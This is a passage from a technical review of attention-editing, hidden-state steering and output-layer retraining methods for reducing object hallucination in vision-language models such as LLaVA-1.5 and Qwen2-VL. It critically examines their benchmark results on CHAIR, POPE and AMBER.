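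In PAI's appendix, Liu and colleagues followed an earlier method called Prompt Highlighter and added 1.0 to the attention score of every image token. This increases the image's share of attention but keeps the ratios between patches the same. With this edit, 52.8 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions included an invented object, compared with 46.2 per cent with no edit and 23.4 per cent with PAI. The two edits may differ in how much attention they add to the image as well as how they distribute it, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these captions included invented objects simply because the image received too little attention.

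### Boosting the regions that heads agree on

PAI strengthens whatever each head already attends to, including its mistakes. Song and colleagues assume that a head's attention is less reliable when it is spread over unrelated things, and that other heads can correct it. A separate segmentation model first divides the picture into regions such as "sofa" and "dog". For each head, they add up the attention on each region, rescale it so that the shares $p(c)$ sum to 1, and compute

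$$E = -\frac{1}{\log |C|}\sum_{c \in C} p(c)\log p(c),$$

where $C$ is the set of region types. With two types, a head that splits its attention evenly gets $E = 1$, and a head that puts 90 per cent on the dog gets 0.47. The method then raises each image token's score by

$$s'_j = s_j + \lambda\,E\,\overline{|s_j|},$$

where $\overline{|s_j|}$ is the average size of the score across all heads in the layer, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A scattered head therefore gets a stronger push towards the shared pattern.

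Song and colleagues average the absolute values of the heads' scores so that positive and negative scores do not cancel out. As a result, the method can also boost regions that every head scores low. For example, a patch that every head scores at −4 gets twice the boost of a patch that every head scores at 2.

With this method, 24.2 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained an invented object, compared with 47.9 per cent under greedy decoding and 30.1 per cent with PAI. The share of real objects mentioned fell further, to 68.2 per cent. The share of captions with an invented object also fell from 31.6 to 21.9 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 33.8 to 23.1 per cent for InternVL2-8B. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 84.7 to 88.8 per cent. When plain blocks of neighbouring patches replaced the segmentation model, 37.4 per cent of captions contained an invented object, so much of the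 gain comes from how the segmentation model groups patches.

Song and colleagues also used the method on a four-legged robot that used LLaVA-1.5 to decide where to go. The robot reached a single target in 91.7 per cent of runs, up from 66.7 per cent. These figures equal 11/12 and 8/12, and the test consisted of 12 tasks with ten runs each, so the repeated runs may have added little independent evidence.

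Both methods are very sensitive to how strong the edit is. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 from the two teams, with F1 computed over the objects in the captions:

| Strength ($\alpha$ or $\lambda$) | PAI: captions with an absent object | PAI: F1 | Song and colleagues: captions with an absent object | Song and colleagues: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 46.2% | 75.9 | 47.9% | 77.0 |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 76.9 | 40.2% | 75.6 |
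| 0.5 | 24.6% | 74.7 | 24.2% | 76.6 |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 62.6 | 2.6% | 54.6 |
| 0.7 | stopped | stopped | 1.4% | 16.2 |

At a setting of 0.4 the attention edits do little, and at 0.6 the captions lose much of their content. At 0.7, Song and colleagues' captions name only 8.9 per cent of the real objects, and Liu and colleagues abandoned the run. The recommended setting is just below the level at which the model stops describing the picture. If the edits were restoring a normal level of attention, a wider range of settings would probably work.

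### Contrasting attention inside the model

Two methods move the subtraction of contrastive decoding into the attention layers. Jo and colleagues compute each head's output twice in the same pass, once normally and once with the image tokens masked, and add $\gamma$ times the difference to the normal output. Let $s$ now stand for the image's share of attention, $I$ for the average value vector the head reads from the image, and $T$ for the average it reads from the text. The normal output is $sI + (1-s)T$ and the masked one is $T$, so the result is

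$$(1+\gamma)s\,I + \big[1-(1+\gamma)s\big]T.$$

The contrast therefore also boosts the image, multiplying the weight of every patch by the same factor. For LLaVA-1.5, $\gamma = 2.4$, so this factor is 3.4, and the weight on the text becomes negative once the image's share exceeds 29 per cent. To limit the damage, the method removes the part of the correction that points along $T$.

In captions of up to 128 tokens by LLaVA-1.5, the method cut the share with an invented object from 56.2 to 21 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for PAI. On POPE, it made LLaVA-1.5 less likely to answer "yes". On the random questions, the model recognised 80 per cent of the objects present instead of 89, and its accuracy fell by a percentage point, but on the adversarial questions its accuracy rose from 79.1 to 83.2 per cent. Qwen-VL instead became more likely to answer "yes" and recognised more of the objects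 present.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logits*, instead contrast the attention weights from a run with a clean image and a run with a noisy one. They call this attention contrastive decoding, or ACD. They reason that subtracting final scores damages the language, because the noisy run also gives high scores to ordinary words such as "the". For each token $j$, the new weight is

$$a'_j = (1+\alpha)\,a_j^{\text{clean}} - \alpha\,m_j\,a_j^{\text{noisy}},$$

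where $m_j$ is 1 if noise raised the attention on that token and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that noise draws attention towards misleading places and away from useful ones. Suppose a head puts 10 per cent of its attention on the image and 90 per cent on text, and noise changes this to 4 and 96. With $\alpha = 1$, the image's weight doubles to 0.20 and the text's falls to 0.84. The new weights add up to 1.04, so the edit also makes the head's output slightly larger.

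On LLaVA-1.5, ACD improved only slightly on VCD, which uses the same noisy run. With random sampling, 54.1 per cent of captions contained an invented object without either method, 51.8 per cent with VCD and 51.0 per cent with ACD. Greedy decoding alone has given lower figures in several studies. ACD's captions mentioned more real objects, 78.3 per cent instead of 73.4. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 23.2 per cent to 22.6 with VCD and 20.8 with ACD. ACD's clearest advantage was that it produced no malformed output on the MME questions, whereas VCD did so on 69.2 per cent of them.

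Like VCD, ACD biases the model towards answering "yes". On adversarial POPE questions, ACD raised LLaVA-1.5's recall from 72.7 to 87.1 per cent but lowered its precision from 83.1 to 74.8. These figures imply that the model answered "yes" to about 30 per cent of the questions about absent objects, twice as many as without ACD.

As evidence for their account, Chen and colleagues report that the tokens where noise lowered attention were mostly on real objects, while those where it raised attention were mostly on "hallucinated regions", which they identify with CHAIR. It is unclear what these regions are, because CHAIR identifies invented words, and an invented object has no location in the image.

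### Borrowing attention from caption prompts

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends more to the image when asked for a description than when asked a specific question. Attention was higher in 66 per cent of the heads and 30 of the 32 layers. They assume that the state a caption prompt produces helps the model see the image better, and that this state can be transferred to other questions.

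They ran 1,000 images from LLaVA's training data with a question and again with a caption prompt. For each head they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the head's output, with its attention to text blocked, and kept the 100 heads where this worked best. The average difference between the two outputs gives one vector per head:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(O_b^{\text{caption}} - O_b^{\text{question}}\big).$$

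When the model answers a new question, the method adds $1.5\,S$ to the output of each selected head.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 83.3 to 89.9 per cent on random POPE questions and from 79.0 to 84.3 per cent on adversarial ones. However, the baseline sampled its answers at random, and greedy decoding alone did about as well in Guo and colleagues' tests, so most of this gain may be possible without changing attention. Among captions of up to 64 tokens, the share that named an absent object fell by 3.6 points. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, the hallucination rate fell from 63.5 to 51.0 per cent. The rate for PAI was 53.2 per cent, a difference of about two answers.

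Subtracting half the vector rather than adding it lowered adversarial accuracy from 79.0 to 77.1 per cent. So the vector carries something that helps the model answer these questions, but that may not be attention to the image. The final vectors come from the heads' full outputs, which include information from the text, and the two runs used different prompts. The vector may therefore partly encode an instruction to describe things carefully. A caption prompt is also an odd way to represent accurate seeing, because many of the objects these models invent appear in captions.

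### Rewarding sustained attention in training

Training can change attention without any edit at the time of writing. *Remember-R1*, the method that slows the decline in attention during reasoning, uses reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and three rewards for using the image. The one that concerns sustained attention is

$$r_{\text{mem}} = 1 + \mu_{\text{end}} - \mu_{\text{start}},$$

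where $\mu_{\text{start}}$ and $\mu_{\text{end}}$ are the average visual attention shares in the last layer over the first and last parts of the response. A model can increase this reward by attending more at the end or by attending less at the start. One that barely attends to the image throughout gets 1, more than one whose share falls from 40 to 20 per cent.

The full method raised accuracy on MathVista from 51.9 to 65.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 62.3 to 69.8 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version. Most of the smaller model's gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached 60.2 per cent by rewarding only correct answers. Removing the sustained-attention reward from the full method lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 3.3 points, to 62.2 per cent. On the other six benchmarks, removing it lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 points. None of the seven benchmarks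 measures hallucination, so the results show at most that sustained attention helps with reasoning about images.

### Relations need attention to move

A model can recognise a man, a cake and some candles and still be wrong about whether the man is blowing the candles out. In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied PAI's amplification to LLaVA-1.5 at increasing strengths. F1 on POPE rose steadily by 3.1 points, but the score on Reefknot, a benchmark of relations between objects, rose slightly under mild amplification and then fell back to its starting value. The standard version of PAI raised Reefknot's yes/no score from 64.4 to 64.7. Liu and colleagues had already found no noticeable gain on questions about relations and comparisons.

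Gong and colleagues propose that describing relations requires attention to shift from one part of the image to another. They compared 500 correct descriptions of relations with 500 hallucinated ones and found that attention tended to stay on the same patches in the hallucinated ones, which they call visual inertia. Their measure of movement is crude because it numbers the patches row by row, so a shift to the patch directly below counts as 24 steps and a shift to the patch on the right counts as one. PAI made attention more persistent in captions, which may explain why it does little for relations.

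They also tested persistence by intervening. At each step they mixed the previous step's attention into the current one:

$$p_t^{\text{carry}} \propto p_t + \lambda\,p_{t-1}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the yes/no score fell from 64.4 to 47.7. Mixing also spreads attention more widely, so a control experiment spread the current step's attention by the same amount without using the previous step. This lowered the score to 55.9, so about half of the drop came from the wider spread and the rest from carrying old attention forward. These results are good evidence that persistence can cause relation errors, but they don't show how many ordinary errors it causes.

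Their remedy compares each patch's attention with its recent average. It strengthens by 10 per cent the patches whose attention has just risen, and weakens by up to 10 per cent those that stay dominant. The yes/no score rose to 67.2. The gain on POPE looks larger, from 83.3 to 90.5 per cent accuracy, but the baseline figures match, to two decimal places, those in *CAI* for answers drawn at random.

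### Missed objects and invented objects

*Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that models miss objects because they have low confidence in correct visual evidence, and invent them because they have high confidence in false associations. In one picture, LLaVA-1.5 denied that a person was holding a spoon, although the attention heads that best locate objects attended to the spoon. In another, it agreed that there was a sink when there wasn't, and attended to part of a toilet.

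Boosting the image patches that received the most attention made the model more likely to answer that the object was present. The model became more likely to answer that the object was absent when patches that received little attention were boosted instead. Both effects appeared whether or not the object was in the image and whether or not the model's original answer was correct.

This explains why amplification can reduce missed objects and increase invented ones. It is weaker evidence that there are two causes, because a single threshold between "yes" and "no" would produce the same pattern. Any push towards "yes" makes the model report more real objects and more invented ones.

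Si and colleagues' method aims to push the model towards the correct answer to each question. It takes the quarter of the image tokens with the most attention, finds their centre, and boosts attention to a square of the same size around it. If the object is there, the most attended tokens tend to cluster and the square covers them. If it isn't, they tend to be scattered and the square includes many low-attention tokens, which push the model towards "no". Under greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on adversarial POPE questions rose from 83.6 to 85.8 per cent. When Si and colleagues boosted the most attended tokens instead of the square, accuracy fell below the unmodified model's, to about the level of VCD, which scored 79.3 per cent.

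The share of captions with an invented object fell from 50.2 to 46.8 per cent, a much smaller drop than with PAI. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) reports that models hallucinate when they attend too heavily to either the text or the image, and proposes balancing the two.

### What a successful edit shows about the cause

If PAI halves the share of captions with invented objects, attention to the image clearly influences whether LLaVA-1.5 invents objects. This doesn't show that too little attention caused the errors, because strengthening the image's contribution can correct "microwave" to "toaster" equally well whether the model attended too little to the image, attention was normal but the language prior was unusually strong, or a poor view of the toaster gave weak evidence.

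If low attention to the image explains hallucination, an unedited model should attend less to the image when it names invented objects than when it names real ones. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, that difference mostly disappeared when researchers compared words at the same position. PAI raises attention to the image for both, to levels the model did not reach in training, which is different from correcting a deficit.

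Other edits reduce hallucination without adding attention to the image, such as silencing a few attention heads that read text, or KVSmooth, which smooths the stored representations of the text. These edits change different things, so the fact that one works doesn't show what caused the hallucination. All of these edits also run at every generation step, so they change the text that comes before a hallucinated object too.

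Editing a single step with the text held fixed would avoid this, provided that the edit raised attention to the image only to the level seen when the model names a real object at that position. If the model then replaced "microwave" with an object that is in the image, low attention would be a likely cause of the error. If it did so only at much higher levels of attention, the edit would be overriding some other cause.

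## Does steering or editing hidden states reduce hallucination?

Steering the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5 often cuts the share of its captions that mention an absent object by a third or more, but it is less clear why. Steering may help the model use the image, but it may also make the model stop sooner, choose different words or lean towards one answer. Steering changes a token's vector directly, and the remaining layers then process it as usual, whereas attention edits change where the token gets its information.

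### Building and adding a steering vector

To build a steering vector, researchers run the model on $N$ examples under two conditions and average the difference between the hidden states at layer $l$:

$$d^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{i,+}^{(l)} - h_{i,-}^{(l)}\big).$$

The plus sign marks the condition they want to encourage, such as an accurate caption or a visible image. The minus sign marks its opposite, a hallucinated caption or a missing image. While the model writes, they add a multiple of this vector to its hidden states:

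$$\hat h^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + \alpha\, d^{(l)}.$$

A vector averaged over many images contains no information about the image at hand. It can't tell a kitchen with a microwave from one without, so it can only change how the model uses the evidence it already has. The effect is easiest to work out at the last layer. Leaving aside normalisation, the logit of a word $w$ becomes

$$z_w = u_w\cdot(h+\alpha d) = u_w\cdot h + \alpha\,u_w\cdot d,$$

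where $u_w$ is the output layer's vector for that word. The second term is the same for every image. If $u_w\cdot d$ is −0.5 for "microwave" and $\alpha$ is 2, the word loses 1 logit in every kitchen, including those that have a microwave. A vector added earlier can have a more selective effect, because later layers process it together with the evidence from the image.

### One direction for every image

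*Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (2024) introduced VTI, which steers both the vision encoder and the language model. The researchers had found that averaging an image's features over slightly corrupted copies reduced hallucinations but had side effects. VTI's first vector is meant to make the features similarly stable, and it shifts every patch in every layer of the encoder. The second vector shifts the language model's hidden states away from those of hallucinated captions and towards those of accurate ones.

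Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, found that VTI also shortened captions. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5, along with a second test of VTI from a causal tracing study discussed later in this section. MESA is Zhang and colleagues' method.

| Method | Captions with an absent object | Real objects mentioned | Average caption length |
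|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, Zhang and colleagues | 48.8% → 40.7% | 77.7% → 75.1% | 98.7 → 80.3 |
| VTI, second test | 52.8% → 36.9% | 77.3% → 76.8% | 93.4 → 93.8 |
| Nullu | 48.8% → 44.8% | 77.7% → 75.1% | 98.7 → 97.8 |
| MESA | 48.8% → 31.0% | 77.7% → 75.8% | 98.7 → 93.5 |

Zhang and colleagues investigated why captions got shorter by keeping the text fixed and comparing the logit of the end-of-text token with the highest logit of any other token. VTI narrowed the gap throughout the caption, which made the model more likely to stop at any point. They conclude that VTI reduces hallucination by ending captions early. The share of object mentions that were invented fell from 13.4 to 12.0 per cent, but stopping early would also lower it, because invented objects tend to appear late in captions. Comparing VTI's captions with unmodified captions cut to the same length would show how much of the gain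 remains. In the second test, VTI reduced hallucination more without changing caption length, so early stopping can't be the whole explanation. The two teams may have applied VTI at different strengths.

Nullu, a 2025 method by Le Yang and colleagues, edits the weights instead. It compares hidden states for accurate and hallucinated captions, treats the main directions of difference as a "hallucination subspace" and removes that subspace from the weights. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the edited weights are

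$$W' = (I - VV^\top)\,W,$$

so the edited layer no longer adds anything along them. Captions kept their length, but Zhang and colleagues found that the model used more rare words and fewer common ones. They see this as a risk for hallucination. It could also lower the CHAIR score without making captions more accurate, since CHAIR can't check objects that aren't on its list.

The same projection could also erase a single object from the image tokens. If $u$ is a unit vector representing "microwave", replacing each image token $v$ with $v - (v\cdot u)\,u$ removes that component and keeps the rest. This edit would be gentler than the one in *EAZY*, which set whole image tokens to zero. But someone would first have to know which object the model had invented, because the edit would also erase a real microwave.

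MESA tries to find a direction that affects only hallucination. It trains a small network to alter the image tokens slightly so that the model's predictions resemble those it makes when the image is noisy, masked, blurred, shuffled or missing, while the probabilities of all but the likeliest few words stay the same. The steering vector is the main direction in which this alteration shifts the hidden states. With steering, captions stayed almost as long and coverage on AMBER barely changed (50.9 to 50.4 per cent), so shorter captions and omitted objects explain little of MESA's gain.

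One ablation by Zhang and colleagues casts doubt on what the direction represents. When they trained the network only to preserve the original predictions, the resulting vector still cut the share of captions that mention an absent object from 48.8 to 41.6 per cent. Training it only to imitate damaged images cut the share less, to 46.4 per cent. Nothing in the first kind of training favours hallucination, so the resulting vector should have had little to do with hallucination, yet it delivered about 40 per cent of MESA's full gain. Perhaps many small disturbances to the hidden states reduce invented objects. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this, but the main steering experiments in this section don't include that test.

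### Separating the image from the language prior

In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model process 100 accurate captions, once with the image and once without, and averaged the differences to get a raw visual vector $v_{\text{raw}}$. Adding this vector to Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states helped at low strength, but performance got worse above 0.5. At about 0.7, CHAIR fell to zero, but only because the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote nothing.

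They attribute the collapse to a language prior mixed into the vector. To estimate the prior, they compared two kinds of text processed without an image, a hallucinated caption and a refusal such as "I don't see any image here." They then removed that direction from the visual vector:

$$v_{\perp} = v_{\text{raw}} - \frac{v_{\text{raw}}\cdot v_{\text{prior}}}{\lVert v_{\text{prior}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\text{prior}}.$$

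The cleaned vector remained stable at much higher strengths. But $v_{\text{prior}}$ also captures the difference between describing a scene and declining to, so the cleaned vector may be more stable just because it no longer shifts the model between describing and declining.

REVIS adds the vector at a single late layer, and only when the hidden state points too far away from it. Without this condition, LLaVA-1.5 got stuck repeating the word "until", but Qwen2.5-VL's captions were no different. VTI lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on MM-Vet, a test of general skills, from 70.2 to 56.4. REVIS raised Qwen2.5-VL's score to 72.2 but lowered LLaVA-1.5's from 35.9 to 33.5.

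The evidence on captions is thin because Wu and colleagues used only 100 images. With Qwen2.5-VL, the number of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 31 to 25, which could easily be chance. At six strengths from 1.0 to 2.0, the counts were 27, 26, 29, 25, 30 and 29, so the headline result of 25 is the lowest of the six. The share of object mentions that were invented hardly changed (8.1 against 8.2 per cent).

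For LLaVA-1.5, the number of captions with invented objects fell from 54 to 30 with steering, a drop too large to be chance. But the share of object mentions that were invented fell only from 15.8 to 14.2 per cent. This could happen if the steered captions named fewer objects, or if the remaining inventions were concentrated in fewer captions. One steered caption, of a ribbon-cutting ceremony, says in three consecutive sentences that people are wearing ties.

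On POPE, REVIS made Qwen2.5-VL more likely to answer "yes". Accuracy on the adversarial questions rose from 87.1 to 87.8 per cent and recall from 79.9 to 86.4. These figures imply that false "yes" answers about absent objects rose from about 6 to 11 per cent, so the model recognised more of the objects that were present but also hallucinated more. A vector added near the output would have this effect, because it raises the score of "yes" by a similar amount whatever the picture shows.

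At a steering strength of 1.5, LLaVA-1.5 responded "image.jpg" when asked to describe a photograph of a girl playing tennis. Wu and colleagues speculate that the steering vector encodes the abstract idea of a picture. That would make sense, because the vector was built from the difference between having any image and having none.

### A new vector for each image

A vector computed from the image itself could contain the details that an average loses. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, built their method, VISTA, around this idea. At each layer, it takes the hidden state of the last prompt token with the image and subtracts the hidden state of the same token without it. It adds a small multiple $\lambda$ of the difference $d$ at every layer and then restores the original length of the hidden state:

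$$\hat h = (h+\lambda d)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h+\lambda d\rVert}.$$

Li, Shi and colleagues started from a logit lens analysis of LLaVA-1.5 as it described 500 COCO images. GPT-4o listed the real things the model mentioned, the real things it left out and the things it invented. Over the course of the caption, words for real things fell in the logit lens ranking and words for invented things rose. Words for real things the model never mentioned ranked around 5,000th out of 32,000, which the researchers take as a sign that the model perceives more than it expresses. It is hard to say whether 5,000th is high without the ranks of absent objects that the model also never mentioned. The rise of invented words is partly a result of selecting words the model eventually used, since most of them appear late in the caption.

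VISTA also mixes in the logits of the five layers before the last, with a weight of 0.3. With greedy decoding, it reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 46.4 to 20.4 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, from 56.8 to 31.4 for Shikra, from 35.2 to 19.8 for MiniGPT-4 and from 38.0 to 27.4 for InstructBLIP. Most of the gain seems to have come from the steering vector, since mixing the logits alone gave 42.8 per cent on LLaVA-1.5.

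However, the captions may also have become shorter. All four of the paper's sample captions from MiniGPT-4 are shorter after steering, and one, describing a tennis player, shrank from 88 words to 40. The main results don't include caption lengths. The F1 score for objects stayed fairly stable at moderate strengths and dropped when the steering was too strong.

For POPE, Li, Shi and colleagues cut the steering strength from 0.17 to 0.01 for LLaVA-1.5, because visual information has no time to fade in a one-word answer. Accuracy rose from 84.8 to 86.2 per cent under greedy decoding, but this gain is hard to attribute to steering this weak.

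A steering vector built separately for each image may not depend on that image's details. The difference between a model's hidden states with and without a picture of a kitchen reflects both the kitchen's contents and the presence of an image. One test would be to steer the kitchen caption with a vector from a photograph of a beach. If this removed an invented microwave just as well as the kitchen vector did, the effect would come from the presence of an image.

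### Reusing the first hidden state

Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, reuse the last layer's hidden state for the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. They call this state the context embedding. In InstructBLIP, it was more similar to words for objects in the image than to words for objects the model invented.

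They also asked how early the model settles on a word. They took the 40 most probable words at the last layer, the set $S_{40}$, and used the logit lens to measure how much probability each earlier layer $l$ already gave them:

$$M(l) = \sum_{w\in S_{40}} p_l(w).$$

In InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, this sum rose earlier for real objects than for invented ones, and the gap was clearest between about layers 20 and 30. Fazli and colleagues conclude that models settle on truthful words in earlier layers. But a model may also settle later on any difficult word, such as one for a small or half-hidden object, whether or not the object is there. Real and invented objects also tend to appear at different points in the caption, which undermined several attention-based detectors. Comparing words with the same final probability and position would show whether depth adds any information beyond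 those two factors.

Their method mixes the context embedding $c$ into the hidden state at layer 10, using $\hat h = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha c$. In the static version $\alpha$ is constant. The dynamic version makes $\alpha$ larger when the average of $M$ over all layers, $\bar M$, is low:

$$\alpha_t = \max\!\Big(\alpha_{\max}\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\bar M}{\beta}\Big),\,0\Big).$$

The static version lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object from 55.2 to 35.2 per cent, and the dynamic version to 34.0. For LLaVA-NeXT, the share fell from 33.0 to 26.0 per cent with the static version and to 26.4 with the dynamic one. Adjusting the strength to the depth at which a word settles therefore made little difference, although it requires a second run of the model for every word.

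One of the paper's examples suggests a simpler explanation, that the method may reduce hallucination by introducing fewer new objects. When InstructBLIP was about to begin a sentence with "There", $\bar M$ was only 0.11. With $\alpha_{\max}=0.4$ and $\beta=0.7$, the formula gives a strength of about 0.39, close to the 0.38 that the paper reports. The model wrote "The" instead and avoided describing something that was not in the picture. Captions from these models usually begin with "The image", so the context embedding should itself favour "The". *First Logit Boosting* found that sentences beginning with "The" tend to return to objects the model has already described. Coverage on AMBER is consistent with a small effect of this kind, since it fell from 50.4 to 48.1 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 while the share of hallucinated captions fell from 48.1 to 25.0 per cent.

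### Tracing where object information travels

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, measured which components carry information about an object and then amplified them. The team, which also developed *CAI*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat about objects present in 500 COCO images. They added noise to each image until the probability of "yes" dropped, then replaced one internal activation at a time with its value from the clean-image run. This method is called activation patching. The recovery rate, $RR$, is the share of the lost probability that each replacement restores.

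They did this for attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and hidden states in all 32 layers. They also split the input into seven groups of tokens, including the image tokens that show the object, the word that names it and the last token of the prompt.

Attention mattered most at the last token in the middle layers, where attention to the object's image tokens and its name rose sharply from around layer 15. The feed-forward blocks mattered first at the object's image tokens, then at the word naming the object in the middle layers, and finally at the last token. Hidden states followed a similar path, with most of the effect at the image tokens in layers 0 to 10 and at the last token from layer 18 onwards. So the evidence reaches the last token, where the model produces its answer, about halfway through the network.

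Every question was about an object in the picture, so the right answer was always "yes". A component that pushes towards "yes" regardless of the image would also get a high recovery rate. The experiment also can't show why a model accepts an object that isn't there.

The resulting remedy, Intermediate Representation Injection, takes the last token's attention outputs $a^{(k)}$ from the three layers with the highest recovery rates, the set $K$, and adds them again in later layers:

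$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \lambda \sum_{k\in K,\;k<l} RR_k\, a^{(k)}.$$

It does the same for the feed-forward outputs and restores the original vector length. This amplifies all the information the middle layers gathered, including misleading information, such as features of a piece of papaya that looked like an apple.

For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8 to 34.6 per cent. The average caption grew slightly, from 93.4 to 95.8 words, and the share of real objects mentioned rose from 77.3 to 78.2 per cent. Among these methods, this is the strongest sign that editing internal vectors can improve captions without making them shorter or less complete. The share of captions with an absent object also fell from 24.8 to 14.2 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 37.2 to 30.7 per cent for InternVL2-8B. Qwen-VL-Chat's drop from 2.8 to 1.0 per cent means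 little, because its captions averaged about five words.

The POPE results are less convincing. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on adversarial questions rose from 79.0 to 85.2 per cent, but the starting score matches the one *CAI* reports for random sampling, and greedy decoding alone does about as well as the method.

The ablations support the choice of layers more than the choice of components. Using only the first ten layers gave 78.5 per cent on the same questions, and using only the last ten gave 80.4. But injecting only attention outputs gave 84.9 per cent and injecting only feed-forward outputs gave 85.1, so either one alone works almost as well as both together. Ignoring the recovery rates when weighting the layers lowered the score by less than one point.

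### Retraining only the output layer

Li, Zhou and colleagues inferred from their probes that the bias behind hallucination is in the output layer. Obliviate tests this claim by retraining only that layer, about 2 per cent of the parameters, which leaves the hidden states unchanged.

The training examples come from the model's own mistakes. The researchers had each model describe images from its training data again and compared the objects with those in the original captions. For each invented object they kept the words leading up to it, such as "the room also contains a", along with the object. Training then makes these passages $\delta$ less likely while it keeps teaching the correct text $y$:

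$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log p(y) + \alpha \sum \log p(\delta).$$

On POPEv2, the benchmark of masked objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of false "yes" answers fell from 51.0 to 15.8 per cent. But the published scores imply that the model also recognised fewer of the plainly visible objects, 82 per cent after the training compared with 95 before. Overall accuracy rose from 72.2 to about 83 per cent. Part of this gain could come from correcting the model's tendency to say "yes" too often, without improving how it reads the visual evidence.

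Li, Zhou and colleagues also used LLaVA-NeXT-7B to compare Obliviate with training the whole model. The F1 score on POPEv2 was 81.9 before training, 80.4 after training all parameters, 77.6 with a LoRA adapter and 83.4 with Obliviate. These results make the output layer a convenient place to intervene, but they don't show that hallucination starts there. Training all parameters also changes the output layer, so it could in principle have found the same solution. The researchers suggest that it failed because changing every layer disrupts the model's writing.

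Captions are a harder test of the claim, because the same output layer produces both captions and yes/no answers. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object fell from 46.7 to 34.7 per cent. In newer models, the yes/no answers improved but the captions barely changed. Qwen2-VL-7B's false "yes" answers about masked objects fell from 22.2 to 9.6 per cent, but the share of its captions with an invented object fell only from 15.7 to 15.3 per cent. For the 72-billion-parameter version, false "yes" answers fell from 35.8 to 9.6 per cent and the caption figure from 15.4 to 15.2 per cent. If a biased output layer were the main source of these models' invented objects, their captions should have improved much more.

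## How far do the findings and remedies generalise?

Retraining the output layer cut the share of captions with an invented object by about a quarter in LLaVA-1.5 but barely changed it in Qwen2-VL. Many remedies have not been tested on a newer model like Qwen2-VL at all. Researchers usually report results on one or two models from 2023, using COCO photographs and scores that count named objects, so a gain may not carry over to other scores, tasks or newer models.

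### Fewer invented objects, fewer real ones

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested whether six remedies make models more accurate or only more cautious. VCD and M3ID are contrastive methods. AGLA masks part of the image with the help of a separate image–text matching model, then adds the scores from a second run on the masked copy. CAAC lowers the attention on image tokens that receive more of it than their visual importance seems to justify. CEI mixes the last prompt token's hidden state into layer 10. AFTER shifts the outputs of 64 attention heads from those the model produces with an image and a question towards those it produces with text and a question. The group that ran the comparison also developed CAAC and CEI.

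The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter versions of three models on 500 COCO images. The first number in each cell is the percentage of captions that mention an absent object, and the second is the percentage of real objects mentioned.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 46.6 / 79.6 | 33.0 / 64.7 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 53.8 / 80.0 | 42.6 / 69.9 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
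| M3ID | 56.2 / 82.2 | 40.8 / 65.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| AGLA | 55.2 / 78.2 | 29.6 / 59.4 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| CAAC | 38.2 / 74.4 | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.6 / 64.5 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 39.6 / 76.5 | 25.8 / 62.9 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

Hallucination and recall mostly rose and fell together on CHAIR, with a correlation of 0.73, and the correlation between hallucination and coverage on AMBER was 0.70. Fazli and colleagues call this pattern risk suppression, because a model makes fewer mistakes by describing less.

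Both correlations come from LLaVA-NeXT alone, so each is based on seven data points. The first has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.96 and falls to 0.47 when VCD is left out. The other two models strengthen the case on CHAIR, with correlations of 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP, but on AMBER InstructBLIP's correlation is only 0.20.

The paper's claim that CAAC and CEI reduce hallucination while preserving recall holds only for LLaVA-NeXT, where the share of captions with an invented object fell by about three points. On LLaVA-1.5, CEI reduced this share much more but lowered recall by 11 points.

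A method that lowers recall may still do more than make the model mention fewer objects. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that CEI removed about half of LLaVA-1.5's invented objects and 14 per cent of the real ones. But a model that became more cautious would show a similar pattern, because it would drop its lowest-confidence objects first, and these are more often invented. A fairer test would delete the lowest-confidence objects from the unmodified model's descriptions until its recall matched CEI's, and then compare the two.

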